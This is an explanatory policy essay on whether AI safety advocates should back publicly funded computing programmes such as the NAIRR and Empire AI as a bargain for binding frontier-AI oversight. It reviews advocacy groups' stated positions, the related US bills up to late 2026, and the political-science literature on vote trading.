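# Should AI safety advocates back public compute to win support for frontier oversight?

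## What is public compute, and why might it be offered in exchange for oversight?

Public compute is computing power that a government owns, funds or subsidises for those who could not buy enough of it themselves, mainly university researchers, small companies and public bodies. Governments have long paid for supercomputers to forecast the weather, model the climate and simulate nuclear weapons. Public compute has gained new supporters as AI has grown, because training the largest models now costs more than a university can spend.

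AI safety advocates, who campaign for protection against severe harm from advanced AI, mostly want frontier oversight, meaning legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, such as writing safety plans, testing models, reporting incidents and submitting to audits. If a legislator introduces such a bill, the large developers may object, as expected. But professors, open-source programmers and startup founders may object too, even though many of them will never have the money to train a model of the size the bill covers. These critics lack computing power, so the advocate could endorse a public computing programme, or write one into the bill, and hope that some of them will support the bill or at least stop opposing it. The drawback is that the same chips can help people make AI more powerful.

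In 2024, California legislators paired duties on frontier developers with a proposed public computing cluster, CalCompute, in a bill called SB 1047. The bill set off an intense debate, according to *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Measuring compute

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI models (build them from data) and run them. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that are good at doing many calculations at once and that engineers first designed for drawing images.

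The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Researchers measure the compute used to train a model in total FLOP, and hardware speed in FLOP per second. An "exascale" machine performs at least 10^18 operations a second, so it can perform at least 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). A machine a tenth as fast would take ten days to reach the same total.

The chip-hour, one chip running for one hour, is a handier unit for budgets. A cluster of 288 chips supplies 6,912 chip-hours a day. An hour on a new chip is worth more than an hour on an old one, so operators often adjust the count. Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutions in New York State, charges projects in "service units". Its *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* gives the formula as duration times the amount of resources times a multiplier.

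### Three forms of provision

In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) sort public compute into four types: general-purpose state supercomputers, machines that a state provides specifically for AI, networks of smaller regional facilities, and subsidies for buying compute from commercial providers. When public compute is offered in exchange for AI oversight, it is usually as a national research cloud, a state cluster or an access subsidy.

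A national research cloud is a government-run service that allocates computing, data and software to researchers across a country. The US version, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. Agencies contribute data, expertise and time on their own machines, and companies donate. Nvidia pledged $30 million of support, $24 million of it as computing on its own cloud service, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its cloud. Contributors keep their own hardware. Researchers apply through a common portal, and NSF coordinates the allocations.

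In September 2026, NSF also awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre with its counterpart in Texas, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The money pays for the portal, user support and coordination, not new chips. By NSF's count, the NAIRR has supported over 800 projects, but it still has no permanent legal status. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill earlier in 2026 to make it permanent, as MeriTalk reports in *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

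A state cluster is one or more machines that a state government helps buy for institutions in the state. Empire AI is the working example. It has more than $500 million in public and private funding, according to the governor's August 2026 announcement, published by EIN Presswire as *Expanding Access to Academic Research*. A private foundation paid for the first system, Alpha. The Central New York Business Journal reports that the second, Beta, is a $40 million Nvidia machine at the University at Buffalo, and that the consortium itself buys the equipment. Each member institution receives an equal share of service units and distributes them among its own projects.

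The third system, Gamma, needs a new building. In the August announcement, the building was due by the end of 2027, but when officials broke ground in November, the date had slipped to late summer 2028, according to the University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026). A cluster offered as part of a bargain arrives years after the vote. Other states may still follow New York, since NSF announced a $100 million programme for state and regional AI computing hubs in August 2026.

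With an access subsidy, the government gives eligible users publicly funded vouchers, credits or discounts to rent computing from existing providers, instead of building its own cluster. Davies and Vipra give the example of the voucher scheme in the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's national AI programme. In such schemes, the providers own the machines, the government decides who qualifies and which providers to approve, and users choose what to run. A subsidy can start sooner than a cluster, but Davies and Vipra worry that it may simply subsidise incumbent companies and that it leaves the country as dependent on them as before.

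Mixtures are common (Microsoft's credits make part of the NAIRR look much like a voucher scheme), but the differences matter to an advocate trying to win over a particular critic, because even a generous programme can exclude that critic. Empire AI allocates its time through ten member institutions, so a startup or an unaffiliated open-source developer gets nothing from it directly. The next phase of the NAIRR is supposed to give access to startups and small businesses as well as researchers.

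### The compute gap

The usual figure for the compute gap between companies and universities is now dated. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Klyman, Bao and colleagues from December 2024, said that companies had over 1,000 times more compute than universities. Its examples came from the previous year or two. Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available, in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Academics who had any access to GPUs typically had between one and eight.

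Universities have since bought more GPUs. New York's governor calls Empire AI's Beta the most powerful academic research computer in the country, and Empire AI says it has 288 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, a newer generation than the H100. Klyman and colleagues reported that in 2024 the company xAI was training a model on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. If each Blackwell counts as four H100s, which overstates their advantage in training, Beta in 2026 is equivalent to 1,152 H100s, a little over 1% of xAI's cluster two years earlier. The present gap is at least this large, because companies have also expanded their computing power since 2024.

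One NAIRR partner pledged to donate a million GPU-hours, which would keep a machine with 288 GPUs busy for about 145 days but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs busy for only ten hours.

Switzerland is an exception. Its national supercomputing centre had over 10,000 H100s for academics by late 2024, according to Klyman and colleagues, about twice the roughly 5,000 that Nagar and Eaves later estimated for the entire NAIRR. A rich country can therefore narrow the gap considerably if it wants to, but NSF, the American agency in charge, does not expect to close it. Ellen Zegura, NSF's acting head of computer science, said in remarks that appear in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* that there will be capacities "at the very highest end that NSF will be priced out of". She aims to provide broad access one level down, near enough to the top that researchers can test an idea and then find a path to a larger trial.

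Advocates can honestly promise that public compute on the American scale will let professors run experiments they couldn't run before, but not that it will let universities compete with the leading companies.

### Why three groups distrust oversight

Academics fear losing access and relevance. Klyman and colleagues complain that universities are left out of frontier AI, that students can learn how the strongest systems work only by joining a company, and that industry lobbying crowds out other voices in Washington. They do not argue against regulation, and they say academia could act as a more neutral arbiter if it had proper resources.

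*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay by the academics Asawa and Gonzalez, connects the complaint directly to oversight. They take the safety case seriously, including the evidence that newer models help people find software vulnerabilities. But they argue that most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so lawmakers must take advice from the firms they mean to regulate. Those firms also decide which outside researchers get access, what they may study and when the access ends. Broad restrictions, they argue, would then permanently confine development to a few laboratories. About a week before they wrote the essay, the US government had issued a directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They thought this was bad for growth and of debatable value for safety.

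Their proposal is close to the advocate's bargain, seen from the other side. They want new nonprofit institutions that work at the frontier, train researchers and policymakers, and have permanent backing from government, industry and philanthropy. They tell supporters of regulation that such institutions would serve them too. But they want talent and knowledge as well as chips, and they don't promise to support any bill in return. One essay isn't enough to establish how many of their colleagues agree.

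Open-source developers publish their work for anyone to use and alter. In AI the nearest equivalent is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their classic statement of distrust is an essay by Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. His argument goes roughly like this:

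- A capable model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm.
- A rule that the model itself must be safe therefore pushes developers to keep the full model private and let the public use it only through a narrow service.
- An open-weight model can never meet such a rule, because any stranger can retrain it for a new purpose.
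- The few companies that hold full models can use them to build better ones, while newcomers need a licence from a board that the incumbents may come to influence.

Howard expected this to end in a society of "haves" and "have-nots", in which an elite few own the compute. He proposes regulating use instead. A person who does harm with a tool would be liable, and its maker would be liable only if they were negligent or contributed directly. If the duty attached to the model, a volunteer who released one could be held responsible for uses they cannot see or stop.

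Much of Howard's case depends on the premise that developing a model is harmless because it cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. If a model can do damage during its developer's own tests, a rule about use comes too late. Such a rule also comes late for open weights, which nobody can recall. Asawa and Gonzalez, who share Howard's worry about concentrated power, concede that no one has found a way to enforce safeguards on such models after a broad release. Howard's case is also strongest against licensing, and he does not oppose every rule. He favours disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks and audits for certain kinds. Public compute addresses his fear of concentrated power but not his fear about liability.

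For developing countries, the fear is of being shut out of the technology. Nagar and Eaves note that compute is even scarcer outside the United States, China and Europe, and they describe India's programme as being at an early stage. A government in that position could reasonably ask whether rules written by the countries that already have the chips will keep everyone else from catching up. But a shortage of chips is not in itself an objection to oversight. That it might lead these governments to object is an inference, which would need support from their own statements.

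### Three reasons to back public compute

Some arguments for public compute do not depend on whether it wins over opponents of oversight. Nagar and Eaves make an economic one. They argue that scientific knowledge is a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from benefiting and one person's use leaves no less for others. Its producers therefore capture little of its value and depend on outside funding. If research now needs compute as it needs laboratories, governments should help pay for it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, focuses instead on control. He observes that only a handful of firms and states have frontier clusters, and he counts public programmes such as the NAIRR among the ways communities could hold AI resources in common.

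Another reason to support public compute is that it helps safety research. NSF lists interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), security and trust among the NAIRR's goals, and Davies and Vipra name safety research among the uses that AI-focused public machines serve well. But an advocate who cared only about safety research would ask for compute reserved for that research, and would have no particular reason to want a cluster open to everybody. OpenAI's pledge to the NAIRR pilot included up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts, a small amount compared with the general-purpose pledges from Nvidia and Microsoft.

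The remaining reason to back public compute is as a concession, mainly to win another group's support for oversight or soften its opposition. Political scientists call this trade logrolling when each side supports the measure that the other wants more. One person can hold all three reasons, and an endorsement alone does not show which of them motivated it. The reasons differ in what would count as failure. If professors take the chips and still oppose the bill, an advocate who valued the research for its own sake has lost nothing. But the deal was a bad one for an advocate who backed the programme only for the votes and thought it mildly harmful because of the capabilities work it would fund.

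## Which safety advocates have backed public compute, and on what terms?

Outside California, safety advocates have mostly supported public compute to help research, and few have mentioned duties on frontier developers in the same statement. The earliest submissions date from 2022, when the American and British governments each asked for advice on computing for AI.

### GovAI's advice to two governments

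In the United States, a task force set up by Congress was designing the NAIRR and invited comments on its interim report. Heim and Anderljung (2022) responded in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit then based in Oxford. They assumed the NAIRR would be built and asked for changes to its design.

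Three of Heim and Anderljung's four recommendations were about trained models rather than chips. They expected companies to become less willing to let outsiders download their best models, which would leave a professor with free chips unable to study the systems that mattered most. They wanted the NAIRR to run a service through which researchers could query a model that stays on its owner's machines, and to let researchers spend their compute allowance on it. Such research is cheap compared with training a model. They put the cost of training PaLM, then a new language model from Google, at $9 million to $23 million, and estimated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI model, had probably needed less than $100 of compute. They assumed 10,000 prompts and 10,000 replies of about 20 tokens (word fragments) each, which would cost $24 at six cents per thousand tokens.

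The remaining recommendation was tiered access, under which larger grants of compute require more review. This condition would apply to people who train models on public machines but not to companies that train on their own chips, so it is not frontier oversight. Heim and Anderljung did hope, however, that the NAIRR's rules would help set a wider standard for responsible AI. They also suggested one real exchange, in which government agencies would receive compute or data for opening their more consequential models to outside researchers. This would bring scrutiny to government models but would not produce a law on private ones.

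GovAI was more guarded in its advice to the British government's Future of Compute Review. It stressed the risks of systems that depend on large amounts of compute and asked the review to consider how best to support academic research. It did not ask for a compute fund, but recommended tiered access if the review decided to propose one.

In *Future of compute review*, a submission to the same review, another group of AI governance experts recommended more compute for academics, especially those working on safety, security and beneficial applications. They also recommended that the government monitor how developers use compute, because compute is easier to count than data, algorithms or talent, and its supply is highly centralised. They did not offer the compute in exchange for accepting the monitoring, and their summary justifies each recommendation separately. They argued that academics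 with better machines can hold commercial research to account, and that a government with better information can act on dangerous uses earlier.

### The Center for AI Policy's case for explainability

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, has drafted model legislation that would require developers to build AI safely. In April 2025 it endorsed the CREATE AI Act, the bill to make the NAIRR permanent. The group's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) begins with explainability, the ability to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. Even the engineers who build advanced systems often cannot fully explain them, which makes it hard to guarantee that a system won't misidentify a military target or recommend the wrong treatment. Companies could afford to work on this, the paper argues, but their incentives favour "shiny products". Universities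 have better incentives but too few GPUs, which the NAIRR would supply.

The group also liked the leverage, since companies had pledged more to the pilot than the $30 million that it counted in federal money.

The group asked the Trump administration to fund the NAIRR adequately and to prioritize explainability research, but it did not make its support for the bill conditional on either. The pilot's first list of topics included human health, and environment and infrastructure, alongside safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so without priority, explainability research would have had to compete for computing time. The group also wrote that better explainability would enable more capable systems, which it counted as a benefit, so on its view the safety research it wanted is partly capabilities work.

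### Americans for Responsible Innovation and the trade associations

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI and other new technologies, backed the same bill with a different group of organizations. In September 2024 it signed a letter to House leaders. TechNet, a network of technology executives, led the letter, and the 14 signatories also included the Computing Research Association, the Federation of American Scientists and several industry groups, among them SIIA, a software trade association that published the letter (SIIA, 2024).

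They argued that the price of computing shuts out startups, smaller public universities and community colleges. They also argued that the United States must not fall behind China, whose AI funding one forecast put above $38 billion by 2027. They mentioned that the NAIRR would help researchers develop safe and trustworthy AI, but they asked for no rules on developers.

ARI's own reasons are similar. MacKenzie writes in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* that ARI endorsed the current bill as soon as its sponsors introduced it, and quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, who wants more Americans to have "a seat at the table". Carson also counts it as a benefit that bringing more people into the field "accelerates innovation". An advocate who backed public compute as a reluctant concession would see that acceleration as a drawback.

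Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) does want binding oversight. In April 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to Lieu's office. It would have made permanent both the NAIRR and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. ARI responded that if the bill was a prelude to a national framework, that framework had to begin with mandatory testing and evaluation. But it did not make such testing a condition of its support for the NAIRR.

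### Science ten times faster

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored California's SB 1047, has joined the coalition for the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP). Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich lead the project, which aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, the Action Fund promises support for "bold, responsible investments in AI, compute, and scientific infrastructure" and gives biosecurity and clean energy as examples of problems that AI might help solve. The Action Fund wants the investments to safeguard national security, but the document does not mention legal duties on developers.

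The announcement is weak evidence of support for public compute, because it endorses no particular programme and does not say who should own the machines. It is more definite about speed, which is some evidence against the view that safety groups accept compute programmes only grudgingly. Rounds and Heinrich also sponsor the Senate's CREATE AI Act, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the group joined to earn their goodwill.

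### The letter of November 2024

The largest show of support for the CREATE AI Act was an open letter of 18 November 2024 to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Stanford HAI's *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (2024) counts 78 signatories, of which 51 were universities, campuses or university systems and 27 were companies and nonprofits. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed, as did Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes them.

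The signatories wanted Congress to pass and fund the bill before the end of the year. They wrote about competition with China, workforce training, and AI's potential uses in drug discovery, weather forecasting and chip design. They also wanted a wider range of perspectives in AI research. On safety, they expressed only the hope that the country would lead in "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". They did not ask for tests, incident reports or audits of frontier models.

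Anthropic is the signatory readers will most associate with safety, but it is also a developer that frontier oversight would regulate, and it is hard to infer any one signatory's reasons from a joint letter. None of the advocacy groups discussed above signed.

This weakens a safety advocate's bargaining position. Academics and open-source developers, two of the groups the advocate wants to win over, already had support for public compute from some of the largest AI companies, including Google and Meta, and those companies had asked for nothing in return. An endorsement from a safety group would have been the 79th signature. Groups that already have this much support have little reason to accept oversight in exchange for more.

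The bill did not pass, despite its 78 signatures. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had called it "low-hanging fruit" but said that, with so few weeks left, it would have to be attached to legislation that Congress was bound to pass. The coalition was short of floor time, so a safety group that could secure some would have contributed more than its signature.

Four days after one coalition asked Congress for compute in the open letter, the Center for AI Policy and eleven other organisations sent Congress a letter asking for safety measures. The center's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* (2024) describes the bills they wanted, which would support safety research, strengthen federal work on AI standards and improve how the government evaluates AI risks. It does not mention the NAIRR. Neither coalition publicly made its request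 depend on the other's.

### The CREATE AI Act in committee

The bill has won committee approval but has not become law. The Senate commerce committee cleared it in July 2024 and the House science committee in September, when it had 67 House cosponsors, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced it in the House on 26 March 2025, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025), and it now has 35 sponsors there. Four senators reintroduced it in the Senate on 29 April 2026.

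The Senate version would place the NAIRR inside NSF and have a competitively selected nongovernmental organisation run it, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that it would also give researchers "structured access to AI models", which is close to what Heim and Anderljung had asked for four years earlier. Both outlets list the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on the risks of advanced AI, among the bill's backers, alongside industry groups, but neither gives the network's reasons for supporting it.

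On 25 June 2026, the House science committee approved the NAIRR compute bill by 29 votes to 0. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* shows that members approved several AI safety measures by the same margin. One bill covered the security of AI systems and CAISI's work, and another would set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI. Members added explainability research to the security bill. Their only changes to the NAIRR bill were technical ones and a requirement that its resources work together. Since the compute bill and the voluntary safety bills all passed unanimously, nobody on the committee needed to trade one for another. The committee did not vote on mandatory duties for frontier developers, which are harder to agree on.

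*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of these bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If he fails, the CREATE AI Act will lapse a second time and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

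### A federal draft with both halves

Obernolte also co-wrote a federal proposal that includes both public compute and binding frontier oversight. He and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They would also have to hire licensed independent auditors and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Section 423 of the draft would make the NAIRR permanent and open it to researchers, institutions, government bodies and small companies.

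The draft formally matches the advocate's bargain, but supporters and opponents argued about a different one, in which national rules would replace state ones. The draft would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, a measure known as preemption. Two groups that had backed the NAIRR had reasons to like the draft that did not depend on compute. TechNet, which had led the 2024 letter for the NAIRR, welcomed the prospect of clear national rules in place of a "patchwork" of state ones. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, which also signed that letter, Maldonado (2026) praised the transparency rules, the audits and the single federal standard in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*.

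Preemption also drove the opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies, including the youth-led group Encode, gathered thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters against the preemption clause, even though the draft contained the NAIRR and the audits. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) objected to what the draft's standards work, training programmes and transparency rules were bundled with. Its signatories thought these provisions were worth having and that Congress could pass them "on their own merits", so they might not mind a package of oversight and public compute. But ARI's campaign shows that adding the NAIRR to a bill will not make a safety group accept a clause it strongly dislikes.

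As a single bill, the proposal would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it in two. The NAIRR went forward in the CREATE AI Act. The duties on developers became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July and which was still waiting for a hearing in September. This is the wrong order for a bargain, because once Congress has passed the popular NAIRR provisions, supporters can no longer use them to attract votes for the contested duties on developers.

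In September, Obernolte said the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. That has since become less likely. In November, Trahan released an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. He is the lead sponsor of the House compute bill, so if they split, the two halves would have different champions as well as different committees.

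### The groups that have not spoken

Some safety groups might dislike public compute because they want the development of the most powerful AI to slow or stop. PauseAI and ControlAI campaign for this, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute have also called for it. None of the four signed either of the 2024 letters supporting the CREATE AI Act, and neither ASME nor FedScoop names any of them among the Senate bill's backers.

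A group's absence from a list of endorsers is weak evidence of opposition. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists an engineers' association, the nonprofit SeedAI and an industry council as endorsers, but omits ARI, which had endorsed the bill. A group may also be missing from a letter because nobody asked it to sign.

### Merits, conditions and trades

The table gives each advocate's stated terms. "Merits" means that the advocate gave reasons for the programme itself and attached no condition.

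| Advocate and date | What it supported | Main reason given | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Anderljung for GovAI, June 2022 | A NAIRR with access to trained models | Outside study of advanced models | Conditions on users |
| GovAI, 2022 | Academic AI research in the UK | Outside scrutiny of powerful models | Conditions on users of any compute fund |
| Experts in *Future of compute review*, 2022 | More compute for UK academics | Accountability of commercial research | Paired with government monitoring |
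| ARI, September 2024 and 2026 | CREATE AI Act | Wider access and faster innovation | Merits |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2025 | CREATE AI Act | Explainability research | Merits, with a request for priority |
| AI Policy Network, April 2026 | CREATE AI Act | Not reported | Unknown |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, undated | ASAP | Faster discovery and national security | Merits |

None of the seven is an explicit trade of compute for oversight. The British experts come closest, but they wanted each for its own sake.

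Some of these endorsements may still have been concessions made under a private understanding, which would leave no public trace. But such an understanding can bind only the few organisations involved. Most of the critics an advocate hopes to win over are individual professors, programmers and founders, who cannot offer support in return for a concession they don't know about.

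## When does offering compute buy support for oversight?

Economists and political scientists have studied political trades, mostly among legislators or governments, since at least the 1960s. Their work helps explain why people support a measure they dislike, and why a deal that would suit both sides may still fail.

### Logrolling, side payments and issue linkage

*Logrolling* (Miller, 1999) describes a deal between two legislators, each in the minority on the issue they care about more. Each agrees to vote the other's way on the issue they care about less. If the extra vote is enough to create a majority on each issue, both get the result they wanted most.

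A majority vote gives a person who feels strongly no more weight than one who hardly cares. In *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argue that both could be better off if the person who feels strongly could compensate the other. They imagine a township of 100 farmers in which four or five depend on each local road and everyone pays for repairs through a tax. If the farmers vote on each road separately, they repair none, because nearly everyone votes against paying for somebody else's road. So they trade votes until each road has a majority. But each farmer counts only the cost of the roads he has agreed to support, though he also pays for roads in deals he had no part in, so the township spends more on roads than the farmers themselves would think sensible.

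*The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) showed formally that trades can help the traders while harming everyone else. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) describes the earlier paper's best-known example, which has three voters and six proposals. Without trading, all six proposals pass and each voter gains two points. The voters then make three swaps, each of which benefits the pair who make it and hurts the third voter. After all three swaps, every proposal fails and each voter ends up with zero points. In a bargain over compute, the outsiders are the people whom faster capabilities work might harm, so an advocate should count the harm to them as well as to the parties.

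A side payment is something of value that a leader gives to bring someone into a coalition. William Riker made the idea central to *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). *Riker in the Tropics* (Leftwich and Laws, 2012) summarises his list of side payments, which includes money, promises on policy, flattery and threats of reprisal. Riker thought that in a winner-takes-all contest a rational leader would recruit only as many members as were needed to win, because each extra member uses up a limited fund and takes a share of the winnings. A leader unsure of the count will recruit more. By that reasoning, a sponsor who already has the votes for an oversight bill should not offer side payments for more, but one who is unsure of having enough votes may reasonably recruit more supporters than the bill needs.

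Chen and Zápal (2019) recall in *Sequential Vote Buying* that President Lyndon Johnson won the support of Charles Halleck, a Republican congressman from Indiana, for the Civil Rights Act by offering a NASA research facility at Purdue University. Johnson was bargaining with one man who could deliver votes, and he could have withheld the facility if Halleck refused. A national research cloud is harder to trade for support, because a professor who lobbied against the oversight bill can apply for time on it like anyone else. The offer would work better on a legislator who wants the programme for a local university.

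In international negotiations, the usual term for tying issues together is issue linkage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe it as a design in which countries commit themselves to negotiating two issues jointly. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, wrote that most of the highly publicised linkages of their day appeared to be attempts to extend a country's bargaining power from one area into another. They argued that linkage could also benefit both sides by letting them complete agreements that neither issue would support alone. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, warns that adding an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy one. The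 federal draft of June 2026 had this problem because its ban on state AI rules pleased trade associations but drove away safety groups that liked much of the rest.

### Four conditions

This literature suggests that offering a group compute will win its support for oversight only if the group values the offer, is unlikely to get the compute anyway, and can deliver support that matters. Both sides must also trust that both halves of the deal will happen.

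Offering compute appeals to people who want the compute more than they dislike the oversight. It is likely to win over a professor who is short of GPUs and sees duties on frontier developers as a nuisance that falls on other people, but unlikely to win over an open-source developer who shares Howard's fear of liability.

The condition that the group would not get the compute anyway is hard to meet. Casella and Macé show that for a trade to benefit both sides through the vote itself, each side must hand over a pivotal vote, one that changes an outcome. The advocates' support for the NAIRR has rarely been pivotal, since the programme attracted 78 signatures and a unanimous committee vote without any bargain over oversight. In Chen and Zápal's model, a leader approaches committee members one at a time and offers close to nothing to a member who could be replaced, because that member's refusal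 would only delay the policy. A safety group that joins an already large coalition for compute should expect to get about as little in return.

In a laboratory experiment on vote trading that Casella and Macé review, a large fraction of the trades changed nobody's payoff because the votes involved were not pivotal. Participants liked to collect votes on the proposals they cared about most, whether or not those votes mattered. An advocate can likewise collect endorsements for oversight that do not affect whether it is adopted.

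Whether people who want public compute can deliver support for oversight in return depends on how organised they are. Buchanan and Tullock point out that voters in a referendum can hardly trade votes, since each is a tiny part of the electorate and the secret ballot hides whether anyone kept a promise. Individual professors and programmers are in much the same position, but a university system or a trade association can at least send a letter, testify or tell its lobbyists to stop opposing oversight.

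A bargain does not always require promises, however. In what Buchanan and Tullock call implicit logrolling, a politician assembles a programme in the hope that voters who care intensely about one item will accept the rest. A bill that combines a public computing cluster with duties on developers is such an offer, and it can appeal to a professor with whom nobody has negotiated. But the professor has made no commitment, so he can support the cluster while campaigning to remove the duties.

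Trust matters because the two halves of a deal seldom happen at the same time. Miller compares this to trading apples for oranges when the apples ripen first, so the orange grower has to make a promise the apple grower can believe. Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, argue that a legislature's institutions enforce bargains among its members. Advocacy groups are outside those institutions and have little but reputation to rely on. In experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy, which Casella and Macé also review, people voted on a series of issues in turn and could return one another's favours. They did so only partly, and earlier issues passed more often than later ones. Safety advocates would therefore prefer that compute not come up first.

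Chen and Zápal's model gives a reason to pay first. They compare two leaders who buy votes for a policy. One promises payments that are due only if the policy comes to a vote, as when one bill contains both the payments and the policy. The other pays upfront and may spend far more, but does better overall. She can't recover that money by stopping, so having spent it doesn't make her less willing to hold the next vote, and she can pass policies that promises alone would not. But in the model, a member who accepts a payment gives the leader control of his vote. An advocate who helps pass a compute bill gains no such control, so most of the reason for paying first doesn't apply.

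### A test with numbers

An advocate can put these considerations into a rough test. Let p be the chance that oversight passes and q the chance that public compute passes. A subscript 0 marks the chance without the advocates' support for public compute, and a subscript 1 the chance with it. V is the value of oversight, C is the harm from the capabilities work that the compute would fund, and B is its benefit to safety research. Supporting public compute pays when

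(p1 − p0)V > (q1 − q0)(C − B).

The left side is the expected gain from the extra chance of oversight, and the right side is the expected net harm from the extra chance of compute. Both sides include only changes caused by the advocate's support, so the right side excludes harm that the programme would have done anyway.

The following cases use the invented values V = 100, C = 20 and B = 8, so the programme's net harm is 12.

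| Case | Chance of oversight | Chance of public compute | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular programme, critics respond | 0.30 to 0.36 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 6 | 0.6 | +5.4 |
| Popular programme, critics do not respond | no change | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Struggling programme, critics respond | up by 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 6 | 4.8 | +1.2 |

Backing a popular programme carries little risk, and is worthwhile if it raises the chance of oversight by more than 0.6 of a percentage point. Backing a struggling programme has to raise that chance by more than 4.8 points, because the advocate is responsible for much of the compute. The result for the struggling programme is also more sensitive to the estimate of harm, C. If C were 50 instead of 20, the expected harm would rise to 2.1 for the popular programme, still well below the gain, but to 16.8 for the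 struggling one, nearly three times the gain.

The popular programme is the most attractive case in the table, but the hardest to bring about. If critics value the compute at G and would lose L from oversight, they gain from the exchange only when (q1 − q0)G exceeds (p1 − p0)L. For the popular programme, G must be more than 1.2 times L, so critics must want the compute more than they dislike the oversight. For the struggling programme, G need only exceed 0.15 times L. Supporting a programme that is likely to pass anyway does little harm, but it gives critics little reason to change their position. If they still move by six points, the cause is probably something else, such as goodwill or the impression that the advocates are not simply hostile to AI.

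The test leaves out what else the advocates could have done with their time and credibility. It also assumes that they can estimate p1 − p0, which is usually the least certain number because nobody observes how a bill would have fared without an endorsement.

### How the bargain fails

The most obvious danger is that public compute passes and oversight does not. On the invented numbers, this leaves the advocate 0.6 worse off with the popular programme and 4.8 worse off with the struggling one. In the struggling programme's case, a safety group has also used its influence to create a programme it thought harmful.

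Putting both halves in one bill only partly protects against this. Miller notes that legislators outside a logrolling coalition can try to break it by proposing to remove an item or two, which would suit everyone except those items' beneficiaries. An amendment to strike the duties would appeal to everyone who supported the bill only for the compute. A sponsor may also divide the bill, as the drafters of the federal proposal did. A clause that withholds the compute money until the duties take effect is a stronger safeguard, but it makes the offer slower and less attractive, and a later legislature can repeal it.

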